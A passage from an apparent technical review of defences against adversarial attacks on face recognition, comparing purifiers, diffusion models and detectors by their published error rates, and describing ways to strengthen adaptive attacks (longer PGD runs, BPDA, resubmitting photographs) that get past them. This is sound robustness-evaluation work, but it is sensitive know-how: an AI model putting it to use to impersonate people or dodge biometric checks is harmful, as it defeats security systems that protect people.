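- At a threshold of 0.2, FGSM broke 13.74% of genuine pairs with a budget of 0.04, 55.65% with 0.1 and 93.08% with 0.2.
- It broke all of them with a budget of 0.75, which makes the perturbation three quarters as long as the image itself.
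- Random search broke far fewer genuine pairs than PGD, as the random-noise tests showed.

The defence passes every check, but the second check compares a transfer attack with one-step FGSM, and the unaware PGD attack in the main results is a harder comparison. That attack reached 29.77%, more than adaptive iterated FGSM at 26.73%. PGD and iterated FGSM are nearly the same algorithm, so the adaptive run was probably too short or poorly tuned. The adaptive PGD result of 63.32% removes the suspicion of masking in this case, but it also shows how much an attack's success depends on its settings.

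Ren and colleagues then tried BPDA, replacing the random draw on the backward pass with a fixed rule that selects every eigenvector with a probability above 0.5. This rule has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so if applied literally, it sends the gradient through the projection alone. The EER under PGD rose from 63.32% to 68.19%, so the gradient through the selection network seems to add little to the attack and may even hinder it.

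None of these checks shows whether an attack has run long enough. The 100-iteration run raised the EER by 25 points, five times as much as BPDA did. Ren and colleagues do not report a longer run, one that combines 100 iterations with BPDA, or one that averages over draws. A capable attacker can therefore raise the error rate to at least 88.37%, and it may not have levelled off there.

### Attacking a stand-in for the defence

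The artificial immune system, Ren and colleagues' later version of this purifier, has an EER of 38.68% under adaptive PGD, compared with 14.19% when the attacker is unaware of the defence. Ren and colleagues computed the adaptive attack through a fixed projection onto the leading 1,500 eigenvectors, not through the defence itself, so the apparently large improvement on perturbation inactivation may be overstated. They reason that, because every selection the purifier can make is a subset of these eigenvectors, the attack will tend to produce perturbations that any selection lets through.

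However, the purifier uses only about 500 eigenvectors, so an attack on the fixed projection can put most of its perturbation into the other 1,000. The attack also leaves out the network that selects the eigenvectors. An attacker who knew which eigenvectors the purifier selects for a photograph could put the whole perturbation into those.

The same attacked photographs were also surprisingly ineffective against ArcFace without a defence, with an EER of 54.86% compared with 99.71% for ordinary PGD. Ren and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which getting past the defence makes the attack less effective against the undefended network, but a weak attack would explain the result equally well. In their earlier tests, adaptive PGD through a fixed projection onto 2,000 eigenvectors reached an EER of 99.03%, so a projection of this kind does not by itself prevent a strong attack.

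A proper test would have needed little new code, because the training program already computes FGSM attacks through the embedder and a copy of the purifier. Repeating that step within the budget gives adaptive PGD. Until someone runs that test, the 38.68% figure should not be compared with the 63.32% or 88.37% for perturbation inactivation.

### Diffusion purifiers on faces

Wang and colleagues tested four purifiers in front of InsightFace, an ArcFace model. Their adaptive attack is a version of SGADV, the iterated attack on similarity scores. It runs for up to 1,000 steps with a perturbation limit of 0.03 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how many of 500 impersonation attempts succeeded.

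| Defence | SGADV, unaware | APGD, unaware | APGD with EOT | SGADV, adaptive | SGADV, adaptive, randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation inactivation | 16.4% | 24.2% | 20.4% | 87.6% | – |
| DiffPure | 5.0% | 17.4% | 17.6% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Window mean filter | 6.2% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 80.4% | 98.8% |
| IWMF-Diff | 3.2% | 6.6% | 5.0% | 77.4% | 92.0% |

DiffPure stopped 95% of impersonations by attackers who didn't know about it but almost none by adaptive attackers, even though it ran at a stricter threshold than the others. IWMF-Diff, which blurs the photograph with the window mean filter before the diffusion step, did better but still let through more than three quarters of adaptive impersonations. Results with FaceNet were similar, with 93.6% getting past DiffPure and 77.8% getting past IWMF-Diff. Wang and colleagues did not test adaptive dodging attacks, in which someone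 tries to avoid a match, so it is unknown how often these would succeed against the purifiers.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the resistance to the random placement of the filter's windows. An attacker could fit the perturbation to fixed windows. Switching off the randomness raised the attack's success rate against IWMF-Diff from 77.4% to 92.0%, which supports their explanation. Switching it off made no real difference for DiffPure.

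They also point to the APGD attack with EOT, which was designed for random defences and succeeded at most 20.4% of the time. Its results are hard to accept as evidence because they are almost the same as those of APGD computed against the bare embedder, and lower on three of the four defences. An attack that used the defence's gradient should have done better than one that ignored the defence, as adaptive SGADV did. The EOT attack probably did not differentiate through the purifier, or 40 steps were too few.

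The adaptive SGADV attack could be stronger. Against the filter and the diffusion methods, it uses the identity form of BPDA, which takes the gradient at the purified image and applies it to the input unchanged. It also draws the randomness only once per step, so it doesn't average gradients over several draws. Approximating the gradient needlessly weakens the attack on the window mean filter, because once the windows are drawn, the filter only takes averages and has an exact gradient. The 77.4% success rate against IWMF-Diff is therefore best read as a minimum for an adaptive attacker.

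Computing time may explain the shortcuts. Wang and colleagues needed 458.5 seconds to purify 500 photographs with IWMF-Diff. At that speed, 1,000 attack steps on all 500 would take more than five days, and averaging 20 draws at every step would take 106 days. A developer with less time should attack fewer pairs thoroughly before trying to attack all of them with a weak method.

### How much randomness should count

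The same dispute appears in re-evaluations of diffusion purification on CIFAR-10. Hoang and colleagues collect results from two other teams for attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255. One team ran BPDA for 200 steps with 20 draws per step. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 92.5% on clean images to 42.2%, and the accuracy of ADBM, the team's own 2025 diffusion purifier, fell from 91.9% to 47.7%.

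The other team, Liu and colleagues, gave the attacker the random numbers as well. The purifiers below use two standard kinds of diffusion model, DDPM and DDIM, with and without a training method called ADDT.

| Purifier | Clean | Attacker knows the random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 85.94% | 16.8% |
| DDPM with ADDT | 85.64% | 17.09% |
| DDIM | 88.38% | 4.98% |
| DDIM with ADDT | 88.77% | 39.16% |

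The two sets of results come from different implementations, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. But it suggests that much of the accuracy that remains under EOT depends on the attacker being unable to predict the random draws.

Hoang and colleagues conclude that a purifier should not depend on randomness, and they propose a deterministic one. It searches near the input for the image that a trained denoiser reconstructs best after noise is added, using the same noise samples every time. Its accuracy was 85.68% on clean images, 84.17% under PGD by an attacker unaware of the purifier, and 69.08% under 20 steps of BPDA by an attacker who knows the noise samples. With a smaller search radius, clean accuracy rose to 91.18%, but accuracy under the adaptive attack fell to 48.17%.

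This attack also treats the purifier as the identity function. The purifier is meant to move all images near a peak of the data density to that peak. Where it succeeds, its output hardly changes with its input, so the identity is a poor approximation. Running the attack for 200 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy only to 67.9% on 1,000 images, but more steps along a misleading gradient would probably not help much. A more demanding test would differentiate through all 232 steps of the purifier's search. Removing the randomness makes the defence easier to evaluate, but without such a test the defence has not been shown to be strong.

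It is unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the random numbers if the face recognition server generates new ones for every photograph. Hoang and colleagues concede that this setting may be less practical, but defend it as a way to get a reliable lower bound on accuracy. EOT is a fairer model of a real attacker if the tester uses enough draws and passes the gradient through the purifier.

A random denoiser also gives an attacker a reason to resubmit a photograph that has failed, because it processes each attempt differently, whereas a fixed denoiser would produce the same result again. If a photograph has a 30% chance of matching on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 66%. A tester should therefore submit each attacked photograph as many times as the service allows and count it as a success if any attempt matches.

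## Telling restored identity features from a shift in the data

A denoiser that lowers the error rate on attacked photographs has not necessarily recovered anyone's identity. Three different effects can produce the same gain:

- The denoiser restores the features that identify the person, so the embedding returns to roughly where it was before the attack.
- The denoiser changes the image so that the perturbation no longer fits. The attacker computed it for certain pixel values in certain positions, and a small change can be enough to spoil it. In Parlayıcı and colleagues' tests, a shift of half a pixel weakened one attack by 55.5 points.
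- The denoiser moves all scores up or down while the threshold stays where it was. Lower scores keep impostors out, and higher scores let dodgers be recognised.

Five tests help to separate these explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Features restored | Perturbation no longer fits | Scores shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare embeddings | Close to the clean embedding | Also close, if the denoiser changes little else | Far from the clean embedding |
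| Reset the threshold | Gain stays | Gain stays | Gain disappears |
| Substitute a crude transformation | Much smaller gain | Similar gain | Similar gain if the scores move as far |
| Retrain the embedder and attack it again | Gain stays | Gain shrinks | Gain disappears |
| Attack embedder and denoiser together | Much of the gain stays | Gain disappears | Gain mostly disappears |

The first three tests need only the photographs saved from the defence-unaware test, so it makes sense to run them first. A denoiser can have more than one effect, in which case its results will fall between those listed in the columns.

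### Comparing embeddings

For a clean photograph x and its attacked version x′, the developer computes three cosines:

- f(D(x′)) · f(D(x)) measures how much of the attack's effect is left after denoising.
- f(D(x)) · f(x) measures how far the denoiser moves the embedding of a clean photograph.
- f(D(x′)) · f(x) measures both together.

Restoration requires the third cosine to be high, and clearly higher than f(x′) · f(x), its value without a denoiser. When it is low, the other two help to find the cause. A denoiser that turns every face into the same grey blur has a first cosine of 1, because the attack no longer affects the output, but its second cosine is low because the blur also removes the person's identity. The third cosine can also be much lower than either of the other two. If both are 0.9, each corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and these angles can add up to 52 degrees,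 which gives a third cosine of 0.62.

Even a high third cosine does not quite prove that the denoiser restored the identity features, since two versions of one photograph also share the pose and the lighting. The developer should therefore score the denoised image against a different photograph of the same person as well and, for impersonation attacks, against the victim.

A small experiment by Ren and colleagues shows why the second cosine matters. They added random noise to one photograph in each of two pairs, one genuine and one impostor, and projected the noisy copies onto the leading 200 eigenvectors. The projection narrowed the spread of the scores and moved their peaks back towards the clean score, as restoration would, but it also changed the score of the clean pair.

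Diffusion purifiers move images even further from the originals. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that attacked CIFAR-10 images were an average L2 distance of 1.08 from the clean images, and that purification with the diffusion model DDPM increased this distance to 3.64. A measure of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The purifier still improved the classifier's accuracy under attack, so it did not work by restoring the pixels.

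Liu and Wei also could not explain the improvement by purified images' resemblance to clean data in general. They compared collections of images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two collections differ in the features of a standard classifier. Purification brought attacked images closer to clean ones by this measure, but across methods and noise levels, a smaller distance did not consistently go with higher robustness.

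They found that the purifier compresses perturbations. With its random numbers fixed, it moved all the slightly different versions of an image towards the purified version of the clean image, which they call the anchor point. Random perturbations with a radius of 1.00 shrank to 0.24. When the random numbers varied, the radius grew to 3.28. A tester who measures the first cosine on a random denoiser should therefore use the same random numbers for x and x′, or the result will mostly reflect the randomness.

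An object classifier can tolerate an anchor point some distance from the original image because small changes to an object usually leave it in the same class, but a slightly different face may belong to someone else. Strong compression is therefore useful for faces only if the anchor point still has the right identity, which the second cosine measures.

### What the published embedding plots show

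Ren and colleagues support their defence, perturbation inactivation, with a plot of embeddings made using t-SNE, which arranges long vectors on a page so that close neighbours stay close. Attacked photographs of the same person lie closer together after purification than before. This supports restoration, but the attack is FGSM, which the defence handles much better than PGD. The plot also omits the embeddings of clean images, before and after purification, that would serve as reference points.

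*FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020) went further and plotted clean, attacked and purified embeddings. Its detector sends only the photographs it flags to the purifier, a network that predicts the perturbation and subtracts it. One term in the purifier's training loss rewards high cosine similarity between the embeddings of the purified and clean photographs. Deb, Liu and Jain used FaceNet for training and ArcFace for testing.

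The t-SNE plot covers 1,456 photographs of ten people from LFW. The AdvFaces attack, which mainly changes the eyes, nose and mouth, moves photographs away from their person's cluster, and the purifier moves them back. The clusters also remain separate, which is evidence that the purifier does not make everyone look alike. Ten people is a small sample, though, and the plot cannot show how much of the lost similarity the purifier recovered, because t-SNE does not preserve distances.

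The match rates come from a much larger test of 484,514 genuine pairs under six dodging attacks. At a threshold of 0.36, the defence raised the share of attacked pairs that matched from 34.27% to 77.46%. It barely changed the share for clean pairs (99.81%, compared with 99.82% without a defence), mainly because the detector lets almost all clean photographs bypass the purifier. Since all the pairs are genuine, a purifier that simply raised every score would also increase the match rate. To rule that out, Deb and colleagues would need to test purified impostor pairs at the same threshold.

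Their purifier does not seem to remove the perturbation exactly. They compared what it subtracts with the perturbations their own generator had added, and found an average cosine of 0.52. For an image with that cosine, even a subtraction of the ideal strength leaves √(1 − 0.52²), or 85%, of the perturbation's length. Deb and colleagues also note that the purifier mainly alters the eye colour and nose, and weakens perturbations on the forehead. It may therefore add changes of its own that help the embedder, as Liao and colleagues concluded about HGD. These changes carry over from FaceNet to ArcFace, which is some evidence that they restore features useful for recognition in general rather than just exploiting one network.

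### Resetting the threshold

Suppose an impostor's photograph scores 0.35 against the victim's and the threshold is 0.25, so he gets in. A denoiser that multiplies all scores by 0.6 lowers his score to 0.21, and the software blocks him. But the denoiser also shrinks the clean scores, so the threshold that gives the old false match rate is now 0.15. Once the developer resets the threshold, the impostor gets in again, because he was blocked only while the threshold was too strict for the new scores.

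Without the reset, this protection causes some ordinary users to be rejected, because genuine pairs that used to score between 0.25 and 0.42 no longer match. The same denoiser would also look harmful in a test of dodging, since it further lowers genuine scores that the attack has already reduced.

A denoiser can shift scores like this by giving all its outputs a common look. Suppose that the embedding of every denoised image is

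f(D(x)) = 0.6 · f(x) + 0.8 · c

where c is a fixed direction at right angles to all the other embeddings. The result still has length one, and its score against an ordinary reference photograph is 0.6 times the old score. If the operator denoises the reference photographs too, the score becomes 0.36s + 0.64, where s is the old score. Two strangers who used to score 0 now score 0.64 and match easily. The same denoiser can thus make the system look very secure or wide open, depending on what happens to the reference photographs.

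In both cases the pairs keep their order by score, so the equal error rate (EER) does not change. A large fall in the EER therefore rules out a pure score shift. But computing the EER means fitting a threshold to the attacked pairs, which an operator cannot do. To test the installed system, the developer should set the threshold on denoised clean pairs, at the same false match rate as before, and use the same threshold for the attacked pairs.

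### The imbalance between genuine and impostor pairs

Zhou and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, so a score shift could affect their results. They probably used the undefended embedder's threshold for every defence, although they do not say so. If they had reset it for each defence to keep the false match rate at 1%, about 30 of the 3,000 clean impostor pairs would have matched under each one. Instead, accuracy on these pairs is 1.000 with HGD or A-VAE, which means at most one false match, and 4.7% of the pairs matched with feature denoising.

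The results on clean images suggest that HGD and A-VAE lower the similarity scores. Both rejected slightly more impostor pairs than the undefended embedder, but HGD accepted about 5 points fewer genuine pairs and A-VAE 6.5 points fewer. Lost identity detail could have the same effect. Resetting the threshold would help to distinguish a shift in scores from lost detail, because if the scores had only shifted, moving the threshold with them would recover the lost accuracy.

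The imbalance is much larger under the Carlini-Wagner attack, where HGD's accuracy was 0.040 on genuine pairs and 0.597 on impostor pairs. A score shift could explain this well. The attack searches for the smallest change that flips the decision, so it probably leaves impostor pairs just above the threshold and genuine pairs just below it. Lowering all scores slightly would then correctly reject many impostor pairs but restore no genuine matches.

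The published figures also allow a stricter check. If a denoiser only shifts the scores, the effect is the same as moving the threshold. After PGD, the undefended embedder accepted none of the genuine pairs and rejected 0.7% of the impostor pairs. Raising the threshold could at best reject all impostor pairs, for an average accuracy of 50%. Lowering it could at best accept all genuine pairs while still rejecting 0.7% of the impostor pairs, for an average of 50.4%. A defence can exceed 50.4% only by changing the order of the scores. The table applies this limit to three of the defences.

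| Attack | No defence | Most that a score shift could achieve | HGD | Quilting | A-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8 steps | 24.5% | 65.0% | 58.8% | 63.7% | 75.0% |
| PGD, 8 steps | 0.3% | 50.4% | 39.8% | 72.5% | 82.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.8% | 50.9% | 31.8% | 13.4% | 61.0% |

A-VAE exceeds the limit under all three attacks, so it must have done more than shift the scores. Quilting exceeds it only under PGD, and HGD exceeds it under none of the three. HGD narrowly exceeds the limit under FGSM at 4 steps, at 75.5% compared with 74.4%.

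Ren and colleagues' results are more favourable to HGD. Against attacks that did not account for the defence, HGD cut the EER from 89.49% to 20.48% under DeepFool and from 41.97% to 17.35% under FGSM. A score shift cannot change the EER, and a loss of identity would leave it near 50%, so HGD must have restored some of the difference between genuine and impostor pairs. But under PGD, the EER with HGD was 49.69%, which a loss of identity could explain.

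### Substituting a crude transformation

If almost any change to the image disrupts the perturbation, a simple transformation such as blurring or JPEG compression should protect the embedder about as well as the denoiser does. The comparison is fair only if both cause the same error rate on clean photographs, because a stronger transformation disrupts more attacks but also causes more errors on clean faces. The developer can adjust the blur or JPEG setting until its clean error rate matches the denoiser's, then apply it to the saved attacked images.

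In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the projection onto 200 fixed eigenvectors is such a control, though not a matched one. Under defence-unaware PGD, its EER is 22.93%, better than the 29.77% of their learned method, perturbation inactivation. A good result in this test is therefore not evidence that a defence has learned to recover identity. The projection does worse on clean images, however, with an EER of 9.06% compared with 1.95% for the learned method.

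A rough estimate corrects for this difference. With 2,000 eigenvectors, the projection has a clean EER of 0.53% and a PGD error of 93.45%. Interpolating between the two settings to a clean EER of 1.95% gives a PGD error of about 60% to 80%, depending on the scale used. So the learned selection probably does much better than a plain projection with the same clean EER, although testing an intermediate number of eigenvectors would be more convincing.

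Two other defences in the same study, PixelDefend and the denoising autoencoder, have similar clean EERs of 2.05% and 2.18%, but under defence-unaware PGD their error rates are 97.58% and 54.07%. All three methods alter the photograph and affect ordinary users about equally, but PixelDefend hardly disturbs the attack, so what the denoiser removes clearly matters.

A defence can lower the EER substantially without preserving the person's identity. In Ren and colleagues' test on frontal and profile photographs, perturbation inactivation had an EER of 20.28% on clean images, yet it reduced the EER under defence-unaware PGD from 99.33% to 42.69%. Turning every image into a grey blur would have reduced it to 50%, so most of the reduction could have come from destroying information. Only the part below 50% shows that the scores still contain identity information.

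Simple controls also show that the choice of embedder matters. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) tests OSCP, a fast purifier, on 1,000 celebrity photographs altered by a 10-step PGD impersonation attack with a budget of 4/255. The table shows the share of attacks each method blocked.

| Method | ArcFace | FaceNet | MobileFaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
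| No defence | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Gaussian blur | 2.8% | 51.4% | 2.8% |
| JPEG | 17.3% | 84.1% | 27.6% |
| OSCP | 86.8% | 97.8% | 84.9% |

On FaceNet, JPEG alone blocks most of the attacks, so much of OSCP's success there may come from changing the image enough that the perturbation no longer works. OSCP still blocks attacks on the other two embedders, where the crude methods fail. However, the test counts an attack as blocked whenever the purified face scores below the threshold against the victim, which would include a face that no longer resembled anyone. Without a matching test on genuine pairs, the figures can't show that OSCP restores identity features.

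### Retraining the embedder

An embedder may do poorly on denoised photographs because the identifying detail is gone, or because it was not trained on images this smooth. Retraining it on denoised photographs distinguishes these causes. If clean accuracy recovers, the detail was still there and the embedder only needed training to use it. If accuracy stays low on people outside the training set, the denoiser has probably removed the detail.

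Kilany and Mahfouz's survey describes image classification experiments in which Guo and colleagues applied total variation minimisation, quilting, cropping and coarser pixel values to ImageNet images. These transformations protected the classifier best when it had been trained on transformed images.

For the test on faces, the developer retrains the embedder on denoised photographs, recomputes the reference embeddings and sets a new threshold. The developer must also compute new attacks against the retrained embedder. A perturbation computed for the old embedder may fail on the new one simply because the weights have changed, and that failure would be wrongly attributed to the denoiser.

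The new attack should target the retrained embedder alone, without the denoiser. An embedder trained on smooth images probably relies more on coarse features, so attacks that follow its gradient will tend to produce smooth perturbations, which survive denoising. If the original gain came from a perturbation that didn't fit the retrained embedder, the gain should shrink under the new attack, even though the attacker still knows nothing about the denoiser. If the denoiser can restore features after many kinds of change, most of the gain should remain.

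### Repeating the tests under adaptive attack

An adaptive attacker computes a perturbation for the defended pipeline, so any gain that depended on the perturbation being poorly matched to that pipeline disappears. Subtracting Ren and colleagues' error rates on LFW from the undefended 99.71% shows how much of each defence's gain under PGD remains against an adaptive attacker.

| Defence | Gain, unaware | Gain, adaptive | Share that survives |
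|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | 45.6 points | 0.6 points | 1% |
| MagNet | 53.6 points | 1.0 points | 2% |
| Projection onto 200 eigenvectors | 76.8 points | 6.5 points | 9% |
| Feature denoising | 68.4 points | 12.1 points | 18% |
| HGD | 50.0 points | 10.1 points | 20% |
| Perturbation inactivation | 69.9 points | 36.4 points | 52% |
| Perturbation inactivation, 100 iterations | 69.9 points | 11.3 points | 16% |

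The plain projection has the largest gain against an unaware attacker but loses nine tenths of it when the attacker knows about the defence, ending at an EER of 93.18%. Perturbation inactivation keeps half of its gain under the standard attack, which is the best evidence in the table that its learned selection does more than disrupt perturbations made without knowledge of the defence. It keeps only a sixth under the longer attack, which the other defences did not face.

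These percentages do not measure how much identity a denoiser restores. A denoiser could restore the embedding perfectly after every unaware attack and still fail against an adaptive one. To find out why it failed, the developer should repeat the embedding comparison on the adaptive images. If f(D(x′)) is now far from f(D(x)), the perturbation got through the denoiser. If the two are close and both are far from f(x), the denoiser removes identity features even from the clean image.

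Randomness in the defence can further raise accuracy under attack without restoring features. Liu and Wei attacked a classifier protected by DDPM on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under PGD was 71.9%, or 59.3% when the attacker averaged gradients over several draws. It fell to 23.7% when the attacker used the same random numbers as the defence. They attribute the difference to poor attack directions, because the averaged attack had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack on the fixed purifier.

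Most of the accuracy that remained under attack could be predicted from how much the purifier compresses perturbations. The prediction used how far the purifier shrinks random perturbations and how large a perturbation the bare classifier tolerates on each image. For three versions of the purifier, the predicted accuracies were 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and the accuracies under attack were 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%.

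The same calculation is discouraging for faces. DDPM shrank random perturbations to 0.23 of their length, which would reduce a change of 8 steps per pixel value to 1.8 steps. That is still more than the 0.79 steps that dodging typically needed against undefended ArcFace in Yang and colleagues' tests. The estimate is rough because it applies a figure from tiny object photographs to faces. An attacker could also do better by choosing face-like perturbations, which the purifier shrinks less.

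High accuracy on clean photographs does not predict accuracy under attack. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, tested purifiers on face photographs using a classifier that decides whether the person is smiling. With a variational autoencoder as the purifier, accuracy was 93.55% on clean photographs but 0.00% under an adaptive attack with perturbations of up to 16/255. With DiffPure, it was 87.62% on clean photographs and 59.12% under the same attack. The test shows little about identity, because a purifier can change a face into someone else's and keep the smile.

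### Robust features and the limits of denoising

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) suggest why autoencoders might restore features in *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*. They argue that an attack exploits information about the classes, whereas an autoencoder learns to reconstruct images without class labels. The features it relies on may therefore be harder to attack.

To test this, they trained an encoder on handwritten digits to feed both a classifier and a decoder, and varied the weight λ of the reconstruction loss. Under PGD with a budget of 20 steps, accuracy rose from 28.8% with λ = 0 to 36.5% with λ = 1 and 39.9% with λ = 4. It fell when λ was above 4. With a budget of 50 steps, accuracy never exceeded 0.6%.

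The effect is weak outside digits. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, they placed an autoencoder in front of a classifier and ran PGD through both. Accuracy rose from 2.58% to 5.14% with 5 steps, and from 0.19% to 0.55% with 10. They also concede that smaller gradients may account for part of the improvement on digits. The argument is even less promising for face recognition. If the features are robust because they carry little information about the class, the equivalent features in faces may carry little information about the person.

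*On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) provides opposing evidence. They knew the exact perturbation, which no real denoiser does, and removed parts of it from 10,000 attacked ImageNet photographs. This left the underlying clean image unchanged, so any remaining error came from the rest of the perturbation. With FGSM at 8 steps, removing half of the perturbation made almost no difference, and removing a randomly chosen 80% raised the classifier's accuracy from 11% to only 17%, compared with 79% on clean images.

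This fits the way pixel changes add up linearly in an attack, where changing a fifth of the pixel values by 8 steps has about the same effect as changing all of them by 1.6 steps.

Removing one range of frequencies does not help much more. Niu and colleagues split each PGD perturbation into four frequency bands. Accuracy never rose above 18% when they removed one band at a time, and it reached 70% or more only when they removed high and low frequencies together. They found the same pattern in the features of an autoencoder, where removing 75% of the difference between attacked and clean images brought accuracy to about 48%.

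Yet JPEG compression, which uses no information about the perturbation, raised accuracy under FGSM at 8 steps to 22.3%, slightly more than deleting four fifths of the perturbation did. JPEG also changes the rest of the image, so part of its gain may come from the perturbation no longer matching the image. Higher accuracy therefore does not reliably show how much of the perturbation a denoiser has removed.

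These experiments on objects and digits do not rule out restoration on faces. A denoiser can leave most of the perturbation's length in place and still remove the part that moves the embedding, which may be how FaceGuard's purifier works. There is reasonably good evidence that perturbation inactivation and A-VAE restore some identity features, because both put many attacked pairs back in the right order, which a score shift cannot do. The evidence for HGD depends on the attack, since it put many pairs back in order after FGSM and DeepFool but left the scores close to chance after PGD. For all three, the evidence is much stronger when the attacker does not know about the denoiser.

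## Costs for ordinary users and choices at installation

Most people who use a face recognition system are who they claim to be, so a denoiser mainly processes photographs that nobody has attacked. Any errors it adds there fall on ordinary users. Ren and colleagues measured these equal error rates on clean photographs, with ArcFace as the embedder:

| Defence | LFW | MegaFace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44% | 1.31% |
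| Feature denoising | 0.94% | 1.93% |
| HGD | 1.08% | 2.44% |
| MagNet | 1.52% | 2.68% |
| Perturbation inactivation | 1.95% | 3.78% |
| Denoising autoencoder alone | 2.18% | – |

At the EER threshold on LFW, undefended ArcFace wrongly rejects 4,400 of every million genuine attempts, compared with 19,500 when perturbation inactivation is added. The LFW figures come from only 3,000 genuine pairs. Feature denoising and HGD differ by about four of those pairs, which is too few to rank them.

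Few operators would use the EER threshold, because it also accepts about one impostor in every 230. At a stricter threshold, a defence can cause many more rejections of genuine users. Deb and colleagues used an ArcFace threshold of 0.36, which gives the undefended system a false match rate of 0.1%. ArcFace rejected 0.18% of clean genuine pairs without a defence, 5.53% with MagNet and 6.29% with A-VAE. Part of this increase may come from lower similarity scores rather than lost detail, in which case a new threshold would remove that part.

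### Turned heads and unfamiliar photographs

The denoiser adds more errors for ordinary users when their photographs differ from those used to build it. The clearest example is the frontal-profile test, where perturbation inactivation with eigenvectors from LFW raised the clean EER from 3.29% to 20.28%. At that rate, about one genuine attempt in five would fail. Profiles are harder for ArcFace even without a defence, but the defence multiplied its error rate by six here, compared with four on LFW.

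Results also vary between laboratories. Wang and colleagues put perturbation inactivation in front of their own ArcFace model and measured a clean EER of 13.46% on LFW, seven times Ren and colleagues' figure. Differences in cropping or in the eigenvectors could explain this, since a linear projection depends on the eyes and mouth being in fixed positions. An operator should therefore repeat the measurement on its own cameras before relying on a published clean error rate.

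Ren and colleagues report clean error rates only for all faces together, as do Tremoço and colleagues for the 2025 challenge, so readers cannot tell whether a denoiser raises error rates more for some demographic groups than for others. This is worth checking because a projection could lose features found mainly in a small group for the same reason that it loses profiles. A developer needs about 1,100 independent genuine pairs from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that one has a false rejection rate of 4% and the other 2%.

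### Running time

A small denoising autoencoder adds almost no delay. Judging by its layer sizes, Ren and colleagues' network needs about 235 million multiplications per photograph, which take a quarter of a millisecond on a processor that performs a trillion per second. A-VAE runs its decoder 1,000 times per photograph. If each run needed as much computation as the decoder half of that small autoencoder, the total would be about 500 times the computation of one autoencoder pass. The 1,000 runs are independent, so a large processor can do many at once.

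A diffusion model cannot save time this way, because each step needs the result of the last. Wang and colleagues measured these times for crops of 112 by 112 pixels:

| Method | One photograph | 500 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Window mean filter | 0.36 s | 0.37 s |
| DiffPure | 3.41 s | 458.10 s |
| IWMF-Diff | 3.79 s | 458.51 s |

DiffPure takes 3.41 seconds to process a single photograph, so a person at a door would wait that long. In a batch of 500, it averages 0.92 seconds per photograph. The filter takes nearly the same time for 500 photographs as for one, probably because the program applies each window to the whole batch at once. Wang and colleagues recommend the filter alone for real-time use.

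### Checking each photograph first

Both costs shrink if a detector checks each photograph and sends only suspicious ones to the denoiser. FaceGuard, a defence by Deb and colleagues, works this way. It trains three networks together on clean faces and needs no ready-made attacks.

The first network generates attacks. It takes a clean face and a random vector of 128 numbers and outputs a perturbation. Its loss has four parts:

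- The cosine between the clean and the attacked embedding, which training pushes down.
- A penalty on perturbations above a set size.
- A reward for producing different perturbations from different random vectors.
- An adversarial loss from a discriminator, which keeps the attacked face looking like a real photograph.

Anyone rebuilding FaceGuard should check the sign of the third part, because two minus signs cancel in the published formulas, which would discourage variety instead of rewarding it.

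The second network, the detector, learns to distinguish clean faces from the generator's current attacks. The third network is the purifier. Its loss favours a small correction, an image and embedding close to the clean ones, and a result that the detector classifies as clean.

Training the detector alongside the generator exposes it to a changing range of attacks. When Deb and colleagues trained the detector after finishing the generator, the detector correctly classified 52.01% of clean and AdvFaces images, compared with 99.84% when the two were trained together. Without the reward for varied attacks, accuracy was 95.42%.

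In tests on LFW, the finished detector missed 46 of 54,984 photographs altered by six kinds of attack it had not trained on. All but two of the misses came from GFLM, an attack that warps the shape of the face. The detector wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 clean photographs (0.31%), and these errors tended to involve extreme poses.

These false alarms barely affect ordinary users, because FaceGuard purifies the flagged photographs instead of refusing them. A rough calculation suggests that other purifiers would benefit from such a detector too. If perturbation inactivation processed only 0.31% of clean photographs, its error rate on LFW would stay near 0.44%. Even if all of those photographs were profile views with an error rate of 20.28%, the total would be about 0.50%. If DiffPure processed the same share, it would add an average of about a hundredth of a second per clean photograph.

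The detection track of the 2025 challenge shows how much the balance between misses and false alarms can vary. Tremoço and colleagues report these results on the hidden test set:

| Entry | Attacks missed | Clean photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% |

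BioLab-0 won with a small convolutional network that learned to recognise each of the ten training attacks separately. It added up the scores for all ten to decide whether a photograph had been attacked. Team-Roma gave its network several extra versions of each photograph, including JPEG-compressed and greyscale ones, which probably helped it to recognise clean images. The SaeidUCC entry labelled every image as clean.

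The grid attack was the hardest to detect, and it was not in the training data. Team-Roma's detector scored a random grid image as more suspicious than a random clean one 77.3% of the time. The BioLab and Polish Samurai entries did so more than 93% of the time.

A service that used BioLab-0's detector and refused every flagged photograph would turn away 34,700 of every million genuine users. Sending the flagged photographs through perturbation inactivation instead would add about 500 errors per million, based on the LFW error rates. Flags are also weak evidence of an attack when attacks are rare. If one photograph in 10,000 is attacked, the detector raises about 347 false alarms for each real attack.

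### When the attacker targets the detector

An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the calculation. For impersonation, the attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

maximise s(x + δ, r) − λ · d(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

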